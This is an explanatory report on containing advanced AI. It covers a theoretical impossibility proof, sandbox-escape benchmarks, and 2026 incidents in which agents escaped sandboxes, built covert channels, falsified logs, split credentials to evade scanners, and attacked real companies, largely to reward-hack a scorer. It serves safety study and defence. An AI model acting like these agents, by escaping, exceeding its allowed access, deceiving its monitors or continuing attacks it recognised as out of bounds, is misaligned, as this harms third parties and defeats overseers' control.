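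Christiano's own example was far more ambitious. He wanted to ask an unfriendly AI to design a friendly one, and let the new system send a message only if a program could verify that it was friendly. One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that the AI could supply a proof, which is usually much easier to check than to find. But someone would first have to define "friendly" precisely enough for a program to check, and Christiano agreed that the test was the scheme's weak point.

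### Can a program decide what is safe?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can perform such a test in every case. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general method can always determine this correctly. Any such method would be wrong about a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite of the result, stopping if the result is "runs forever" and running forever if the result is "stops".

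In this argument, a superintelligent machine is a program *R* that receives data *D* about the state of the world and acts on the world according to the result. The machine is "containable" if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and allows it to act otherwise. The strategy therefore needs a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans.

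For any program *T* with an input *I*, we can build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something that harms humans. Running *T* by itself is harmless, because the proof treats it as isolated from the outside world, so the new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops. If Harm could always classify the new program correctly, it would determine whether *T* stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

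Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by also assuming that the machine can run any program on any input and can take at least one action that harms humans in a finite time. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends heavily on the paper's definition of containment. In this report's sense, a machine that cannot affect the outside world is contained, even if nobody can predict its behavior. Such a machine doesn't meet the paper's definition, because its operators have blocked harmless actions along with harmful ones. Isolation also removes the harmful action that the proof assumes the machine can take, and the proof itself uses isolation this way when it treats running *T* as harmless.

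The theorem rules out only a checker that never allows a harmful program and never rejects a harmless one. Operators can still refuse to run programs they can't verify. A cautious checker could return one of three verdicts, "safe", "harmful" or "unknown", and allow a program to run only if the verdict was "safe". It might reject any program containing the harmful action, without determining whether the program would ever reach it. It would sometimes reject a harmless program, such as one in which *T* runs forever, but it would never have to solve the halting problem.

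Besides, developers need an answer about one machine, not every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar point about the "busy beaver" problem, which is to find the very simple machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols before stopping. No general method can solve the problem for every number of states, but individual cases may still be solvable. In 2021 they reported solutions only for machines with fewer than five states, and mathematicians solved the five-state case in 2024. That solution took decades even though the machines are extremely simple, so developers should not expect to analyze a superintelligence the same way.

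Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that approximate methods might make the error rate very small. But they argue that a superintelligence must be able to run any program and take in the state of the world if it is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so the restrictions would make it useless for the problems we most want it to solve. That may be true, but it would show only that safety requires giving up those uses, not that containment is impossible.

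The halting problem hardly matters for a language model. The model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word fragment it writes, and the operators can limit how many it writes, so they can make sure it stops. But nobody knows how to write the Harm function, which would have to predict what people will do after reading an answer and decide whether the results count as harm. The proof assumes that somebody has already defined harm precisely.

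The theorem applies most directly to the decision to release a system. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce it by imagining a perfect container in which experts test a superintelligence to decide whether to let it out. They conclude that no general procedure could make the experts certain that it was harmless. Developers can keep a system isolated while they look for faults. But if they release it with the freedom to run any program and act on the world, they have to accept some risk that their tests missed something.

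## What escapes and escape tests show

A developer can decide whether to release a system only if the system stays contained until then. For years, the evidence on whether AI would stay contained came mostly from thought experiments and human hackers. Most of the evidence from AI agents themselves dates from 2026.

People tend to use "escape" for three kinds of case, and the differences matter for prevention. An agent may break a barrier, for example by exploiting a software flaw. It may find that a barrier is missing because somebody misconfigured the system. Or it may misuse access that its operators granted on purpose, such as an internet connection it needed for its task. Stronger isolation makes barriers harder to break, but only if operators enable it.

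In an early case from 2024, a missing barrier let OpenAI's o1 model read protected files during a hacking test. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model found a Docker control interface that somebody had left exposed on the host, and used it to read the files.

### A benchmark for container escapes

Marchand and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models get out of software containers. Each task puts an agent in a deliberately weakened container, which runs inside a virtual machine. The agent succeeds if it reads a secret string from a file on the virtual machine, outside the container. An agent that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known flaws.

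The agent can run commands, usually with an administrator's rights inside the container. It is told that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not what the weakness is. Eight of the 18 tasks involve the software that runs containers or its settings, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines.

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional with experience of container escapes, and two other experts largely agreed with the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take that professional less than half an hour. Many of these involve common configuration mistakes, so they test whether an agent notices that a barrier is missing. Most of the harder tasks require the agent to break through a barrier using a known flaw in the kernel or in a program such as runc.

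Each model made five attempts at each task, or about 90 attempts in all, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Success rate over all tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 39% to 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 19% to 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 11% to 27% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 9% to 24% |

The two best models did well at levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and never succeeded at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount.

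GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training reduced its skill at this kind of work. But GPT-5.2 stopped trying in 92% of its failed attempts, often writing that it would need authorization to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped before reaching its token limit. GPT-5.2's score may therefore partly reflect reluctance, which a different prompt or further training might remove.

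Within two months of publishing these results, Marchand and colleagues had tested several newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the earlier limit. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, solved every task at least once. It failed 14 attempts, a success rate of about 84% if it made the full 90. In all 14, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the model's own exploit had crashed it. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about a third of the time, again often after a crash. The higher token limit may explain part of the improvement over the earlier models.

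The crashes are mildly good news for anyone who runs a monitored container, because a crash attracts attention and stops the agent inside from doing anything more.

These scores measure how well a model can find and use a documented weakness that is certain to be present, not how often a well-configured, updated container has a weakness that an agent could discover. The test also leaves out monitoring, hypervisor flaws, side channels and persuasion. With only five attempts per task, failures are weak evidence of safety, because a model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all five about one time in twenty.

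An external evaluation of Mythos Preview provides some evidence about unknown flaws. Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the evaluators gave the model a properly configured sandbox with current security updates, and the model found no new way out. Anthropic treats such results as a lower limit on the model's ability because performance was still improving when the tokens ran out.

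SandboxEscapeBench also shows that even experts focused on escapes can misconfigure a sandbox. During its development, models found four unintended ways out. In two of them, the model logged in to the virtual machine with default credentials.

### An escape on request

In the best-known test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox computer that could reach only a few approved online services. A simulated user told the model to escape and find a way to send a message to the researcher running the test. The model developed a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, then emailed the researcher.

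The model broke through a barrier, but it had been told to try, so the escape is little evidence of whether it would have tried to leave on its own. More worryingly, it then posted details of its exploit on several public but hard-to-find websites, though nobody had asked it to publish anything. Anthropic describes the posts as the model's attempt to demonstrate its success.

The sandbox was separate from the computers that ran the model and held its weights, and the model did not show that it could reach those computers. It had sent messages past a barrier, but it could not have kept running without Anthropic.

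The same technique had appeared in training without any instruction to escape. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes. Attempts succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes, a rate that would produce about 100 unrequested escapes in a million episodes. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the network connection only to take a shortcut on its assigned task.

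Anthropic also found that the model was most likely to try to bypass restrictions when it lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or bug kept it from finishing. The company had tested the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it as an agent, but the worst behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Long sessions were hard to imitate, and rare behavior takes many sessions to find.

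### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. Agents running on these models escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization.

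The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software packages from a shared server called Artifactory, which fetched the packages and kept copies. An agent that gained enough control over Artifactory could use the server's internet connection.

The trouble began in training, two months before the breach. On May 8 an agent received a spreadsheet task that needed files it could not reach, and it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board. By May 26 agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw some of this activity.

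A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run gave themselves administrator rights over Artifactory. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. They traced the activity to the evaluation and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the Artifactory server failed under the load. The next day investigators found that agents had taken it over, and OpenAI took it offline. The company rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed the evaluations on July 7.

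Agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8. That day they also set up a new message board by writing messages as folder names on the server. This is a storage channel, almost exactly as Lampson described it in 1973. OpenAI had closed the old channel without listing the others, and the agents found a replacement in about two days.

On July 9 an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection as intended, but the agent then got around them through the shared Artifactory server.

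On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins that people had accidentally made public. It posted them on the board. Over the next three days, agents used stolen credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the company's production workers, copy four private code repositories and gain administrator access to a cluster.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19 another alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure. When investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI learned of the attack nine days after it started, and almost eight weeks after agents first used Artifactory to reach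 the internet.

The delay came mainly from how OpenAI responded to the warnings it detected. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's tools raised alarms on June 27 and July 5, and people investigated both. After the first they let the agents continue, and after the second they repaired the server and restarted the tests within two days. Bostrom's warning about impatient managers who switch a system back on applies here, although OpenAI made real changes first.

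### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behavior, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent six days at the company and received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

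Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. But of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, apparently because it might help the group and because they were inclined to help other agents.

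No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and in some of them the flaw may not allow an attack at all. According to OpenAI, these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to examine its sandbox and find the other agents.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its secret strings, so they could produce the correct answer to any task. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would show how the scorer worked.

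As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched that check on, so the agents could have submitted the strings on the first evening. Instead, they attacked a company for several days to get past the check.

OpenAI's own report gives a slightly different motive, describing agents that tried to find or steal solutions. The outside account seems more convincing because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had the strings anyway. Both reports describe reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by a route its designers did not intend, and neither suggests that the agents wanted freedom. This fits the prediction behind the Mario example, that a system could break out simply to get a higher score.

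The agents also cooperated in ways the example did not cover. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs to others. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances, such as crashing their target to see what would replace it. Agents acting as recruiters pressured those with little budget left. A container strong enough for one agent may be too weak for hundreds that share what they learn, since any of them can try something that ends its own run.

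The investigation has important limits. OpenAI chose the dates, and nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later, so they did not cover the training in which the behavior developed. There was so much data that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the internal model. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say they disclosed any redaction that hid something important to their conclusions.

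### Missing barriers and misused access

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into the systems of a real organization.

An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, the machines had live internet access, so the models did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information.

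In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name happened to match the web address of a real company. It attacked that company and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry because the instructions in its fictional scenario mentioned a package that did not exist. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because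 its calendar showed the year 2026.

After an internal research model failed to reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. Later in the run, it identified the company as real and stopped.

Anthropic found all three incidents on July 23 and 24, at least twelve weeks after the earliest one occurred in April. Real-time monitoring might have caught them sooner. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

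The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access deliberately, rather than through a configuration mistake, for a cybersecurity test. Scientific American reports that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. AISI ran the test 122 times and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, took the other two.

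In the clearest case, an agent running on Mythos 5 made a sustained and possibly deceptive effort to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept its code, which the maintainer rejected. Other agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could use. AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

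Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which dates the activity to July 25 through 28. AISI contained it within about an hour of discovering it, much faster than the two companies contained theirs, but the first actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after genies in stories that grant wishes in ways nobody wanted. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented it. AISI could have limited which addresses the agents could contact, or required a person to approve any message to a stranger, but either measure would have made the test less realistic.

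The rate at AISI was about one run in 12, roughly two thousand times the rate in Anthropic's review. AISI ran one kind of test with the internet open, while Anthropic searched a huge collection of runs, many of which may have had barriers that worked. The difference in rates therefore doesn't mean that AISI's agents were two thousand times as dangerous.

### The incidents and the six requirements

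The table compares these cases with the six requirements for an AI container that Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set out in 2016. An entry is "unclear" where the published accounts lack enough detail. The entries on reproducibility are inferences from how the tests ran.

| Requirement | Mythos Preview's requested escape | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's three incidents | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
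| Kind of event | Barrier broken, on instruction | Barrier broken, along with misuse of a shared server | Barrier missing | Granted access misused |
| No unintended input or output | Failed | Failed | Not in place | Internet open on purpose |
| Protected logs | Unclear | Failed in part: agents falsified some command output | Held well enough to reveal the incidents later | Held well enough to reconstruct the actions |
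| Reliable checks | Unclear; the researcher learned of the escape from the model's email | Alarms worked, but testing continued | No check caught the incidents at the time | Contained within an hour of discovery |
| Reproducible tests | Unclear | Failed: runs depended on messages from other runs | Failed: runs depended on live websites | Failed: runs depended on live websites and people |
| Secure reset | Unclear | Failed: later agents found and used old keys | Unclear | Failed in part: accounts remained online |
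| Isolation between tests | Unclear | Failed | Unclear | Weakened by the remaining accounts |

The Hugging Face breach is the only case in which nearly every requirement failed, in large part because of one server, Artifactory. It gave the agents a way out, let them communicate across separate tests, and stored what they had learned. This was a common-cause failure, because an agent that controlled Artifactory could get around most of OpenAI's barriers.

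Secure reset failed in a simpler way than the one the 2016 paper warned about, in which programs hide in a disk's firmware. On July 19, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory's storage, and used them to become administrators again. The same day, agents got out of a container through a publicly known kernel flaw that nobody had fixed on that machine, the kind of weakness that SandboxEscapeBench measures.

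Cleaning the server would have removed the keys but not what the model had learned. OpenAI had trained the internal research model while the first message board was in use, and some of this training rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. The model still had this habit when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July. If a model continues to train, resetting the hardware is not enough to make each test independent of the last.

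Accounts differ on whether agents managed to falsify the logs. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, that agents had made it look as if they ran one command while running another. All the cases they noticed were small tests of the technique, aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records, but the transcripts that the outside researchers received did contain false output, so a reviewer can no longer assume that a transcript shows what an agent did.

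The 2016 requirements call for reliable checks, but they also omit what staff should do when a check finds something, which mattered a great deal in July. The 2017 guidelines come closer by recommending drills for supervisors.

### Configuration errors or capable agents?

Anthropic considers its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The company has a good case, because its models did what the test asked, had false information about where they were, and used an open connection. They got in with basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. One accurate sentence in the prompt about which systems were off limits might have prevented all three incidents.

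OpenAI can make a weaker version of the same argument. It had put impossible tasks in the test, given hundreds of agents a shared server, and removed the instructions and safeguards that its customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments after the breach, restoring the instructions and software from its commercial coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack other systems by more than a factor of 100. This suggests that the test conditions contributed a great deal. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven attackers out of 700, and it took only one agent to find the Hugging Face logins and share them with all the others.

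The configuration view explains less well the cases where models had correct information. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued in all four runs. The OpenAI agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds but joined it anyway. Better instructions help a model that would stop if it understood the situation. Anthropic's newest model did stop, which is encouraging, but this was a single run, and Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from it.

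OpenAI had barriers in place, but the agents discovered several flaws in Artifactory that its developer did not know about. OpenAI could have configured the server more carefully and should have fixed the kernel flaw, but no checklist would have included the Artifactory flaws.

I think the two explanations are less opposed than they look, because a configuration mistake does harm only if an agent finds it. Suppose again that a mistake leaves one container in 1,000 open. If weaker agents notice 1% of the openings, they will escape in one run in 100,000. If agents that try every route notice 90%, they will escape in about one run in 1,100, even though the engineers are just as careful.

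Agents seem to try hardest to escape when they can't do a task the intended way. OpenAI's first agent turned to Artifactory because it couldn't open its files, and the message board filled up with agents whose tasks were impossible. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began when a model could not reach its fictional target. Developers could therefore reduce the danger fairly easily by removing broken tasks and giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done. This would not help with an agent that has a different reason to escape.

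It is hard to say how common such behavior is. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report followed within days, and The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. But all the serious cases here come from cybersecurity tests, in which developers tell a model to attack something and often switch off its safeguards, so these cases are a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would attack a third party.

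The known cases may also be a small part of the total. Anthropic found its three only because another company's accident led it to search old transcripts, and the victims it reached had noticed nothing. A company that has not searched its own records can't conclude much from a lack of complaints.

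## What AI laboratories now use

After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the barriers around models in training and testing. They already had many of the tools that the containment papers recommend, but had installed several of them to keep people out rather than to keep a model in. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* defines security as preventing theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, and safeguards as preventing dangerous use of them. In the roadmap, ensuring that the models don't cause harm on their own falls under alignment.

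In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic used the term "containment measures" for its rules about when it could safely train a model. The risks it had in mind already included a model escaping during internal use, as well as a thief using a stolen model to make weapons.

The companies' tools resemble those in the containment papers, but the companies didn't necessarily get them from the papers. Both sets of tools could have come from ordinary computer security.

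### Measures against thieves and dangerous customers

Egress limits are the clearest case of a measure with a purpose other than containing AI. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it explained that the size of a model's weights gives defenders an advantage. It limits the rate at which data can leave its network, and its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights.

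Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a thief has broken into the network. If the limit on outgoing data lets the thief send 10 megabytes per second, copying the weights takes about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, it takes almost four months, which gives the defenders much longer to notice. The limit has to cover the whole network, because a thief who controls 100 machines, each sending 100 kilobytes per second, can still copy the weights in about 28 hours.

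In 2025 Anthropic expected to lower its limits until stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It did not claim to have reached that point. Installing the limits forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

A model trying to copy its own weights would face the same limit. But at 100 kilobytes per second, it could send a 20-kilobyte attack program in a fifth of a second. Egress limits therefore do little to stop a model from attacking another company.

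The security measures in Anthropic's ASL-3 report are meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers. They include two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. This resembles requiring a committee of gatekeepers to agree unanimously before releasing an AI, but Anthropic adopted it to prevent theft. OpenAI lists egress controls among its defences in a statement about preventing misuse of its models for cyberattacks.

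AI laboratories use classifiers on prompts and answers to guard against misuse by customers. A classifier is a program, usually a trained model itself, that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. The system blocks the text if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the model answers, and checking the answer can catch harmful content that the prompt did not reveal, such as a laboratory procedure written in response to "continue the story". A lower threshold blocks more dangerous texts but also more harmless ones.

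Anthropic's classifiers block a narrow class of harmful information, mainly about weapons. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to give detailed answers to most questions in a forbidden field. It therefore also runs more powerful classifiers offline. These can run more slowly because no customer is waiting for them, but they can only find a jailbreak after it has happened. Some users have access to models without the blocking classifiers.

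A classifier trained to recognize weapons information would also block instructions about weapons that a model offered without being asked. But it would let through a command that opens a network connection, because the command contains nothing about weapons.

Classifiers also have to be running to block dangerous text. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Tests of how well the classifiers recognize dangerous text would not have revealed this.

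Other protections keep outsiders from taking over an agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws that could let an attacker control that computer remotely and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The researchers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but when they combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which hostile text that an agent reads gives it new instructions, the attack worked about half the time. The test concerned attackers outside the system, so it doesn't show whether these protections would contain an agent that misbehaved on its own.

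OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later were running in an internal test.

### Isolation after the Hugging Face breach

On July 20, 2026, the day OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a separate problem with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

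In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark's own instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted its results publicly. OpenAI paused internal use of the model after incidents like this one, and restored limited access once it had improved the model's training and monitoring.

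The Hugging Face breach led to broader changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, explains that the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored individual workloads as they met new requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, or RL, a model learns from rewards for its actions.)

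OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that runs model-written code, and for software that a model's output could compromise. The second requirement addresses attacks through a system's output, which Babcock and colleagues considered especially important to prevent. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and designed its network so that taking over one service would not by itself give an agent internet access. The July agents had gained internet access through Artifactory, the shared package server.

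Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, August 31, 2026). It moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to more robust sandboxes and asked unreleased models to try to break out of them.

Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, except to destinations that staff have put on a list of permitted ones, called an allowlist. The company made this change in an effort that began in April, when it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its own growing use of agents.

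Outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards must now commit to similar rules. By default, their sandboxes should connect only to the service that runs the model. The testers should keep the password for that service outside the sandbox and check the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task can be solved before giving it to the model.

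Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if somebody leaves a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false and may lead the model to conclude that the real internet is simulated.

The security of an allowlist depends on the services it permits. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that on September 20, an OpenAI agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool didn't help, the agent looked for another way to reach the web. It found that its environment forwarded queries to the outside through DNS, which translates website names into numerical addresses.

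A DNS query can carry a message because the name being looked up can contain almost any short text. The query goes to the server responsible for that name, which can put an answer in the record it returns. The agent used this channel to ask a public chatbot for help, much as Lampson's program used its bill to send out information. OpenAI responded by permitting only approved names and record types and by adding blocks in two independent layers. It also decided not to resume training that model.

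The incident led to a second pause of almost two weeks. On October 23, OpenAI described its new arrangements, including an "offline world", in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models learn to search and browse in a stored copy of web pages, and can communicate only with authorized agents. OpenAI has surrounded this offline world with restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, traffic filters and systems that halt a run when they detect dangerous activity.

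Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI blocked internet access but kept some connections for performance measurements, logging and authentication. Because of these connections, the setup is not an air gap. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler thought a real air gap would require stationing research teams at data centers around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would justify the cost.

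### AI agents as testers of the container

OpenAI tested its new arrangements much as *The AGI Containment Problem* had suggested, but with teams of its own AI agents instead of a human security researcher. It gave the agents isolated copies of its infrastructure, code and configuration details, and told them to try to reach an outside server, cross internal boundaries or exchange information. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

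The agents found flaws in almost every service that still had outside connections, and each flaw gave them limited internet access. But in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. An agent using one of the flaws would therefore probably have set off an alarm. OpenAI has since patched the flaws and tightened the network, but the exercise suggests that the network's isolation depends a good deal on monitoring.

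The agents also escaped from virtual machines and found a covert channel through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. One agent can push certain data out of the cache to send a one, or leave it there to send a zero. Another agent on the same processor then measures how long the data takes to load. Gligor analyzed signals of this general kind in 1993, but people had to write the programs that sent them. The AI agents worked out this method themselves, although OpenAI had told them to look for ways to communicate.

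OpenAI added checks to its monitoring to detect such communication. It also contributed fixes to open-source software that many other companies use for isolation, including the Linux kernel, Docker's Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers. A flaw in the data-compression tool Brotli again showed the importance of installing updates. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that programmers had fixed the flaw in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

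OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, states that the company still trains frontier models without live internet access and continuously has teams of its strongest models attack the barriers. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls after release. It plans to restore internet access when its safeguards justify it, but Engadget notes that OpenAI has not described what improvements that would take.

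### Monitoring that can stop a run

OpenAI's persistent model also showed why monitors have to look at more than one action at a time. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together when the program ran. Each step looked acceptable by itself, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session for the user to examine.

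OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out. That may have mattered little on a research machine, but the same command could do real damage elsewhere.

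In July, the larger problem was that OpenAI had not monitored every run with tools. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on the main reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. In August it began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that this required about 20% as much computing as the monitored models used to produce their output. By November it monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools.

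NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's system for monitoring agents as of October 29. Simple detectors first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something worrying, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code in isolation to check the evidence. The system refers serious cases to people. It skips the detectors for frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding agents.

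OpenAI also sends the second stage a random 5% of the activity that the first stage lets through, which helps show what the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage lets through a million conversations, and the second stage finds three real problems in its sample of 50,000. OpenAI could then estimate that the first stage missed about 60 problems in total. The estimate would be rough, and too low if the second stage also missed some problems.

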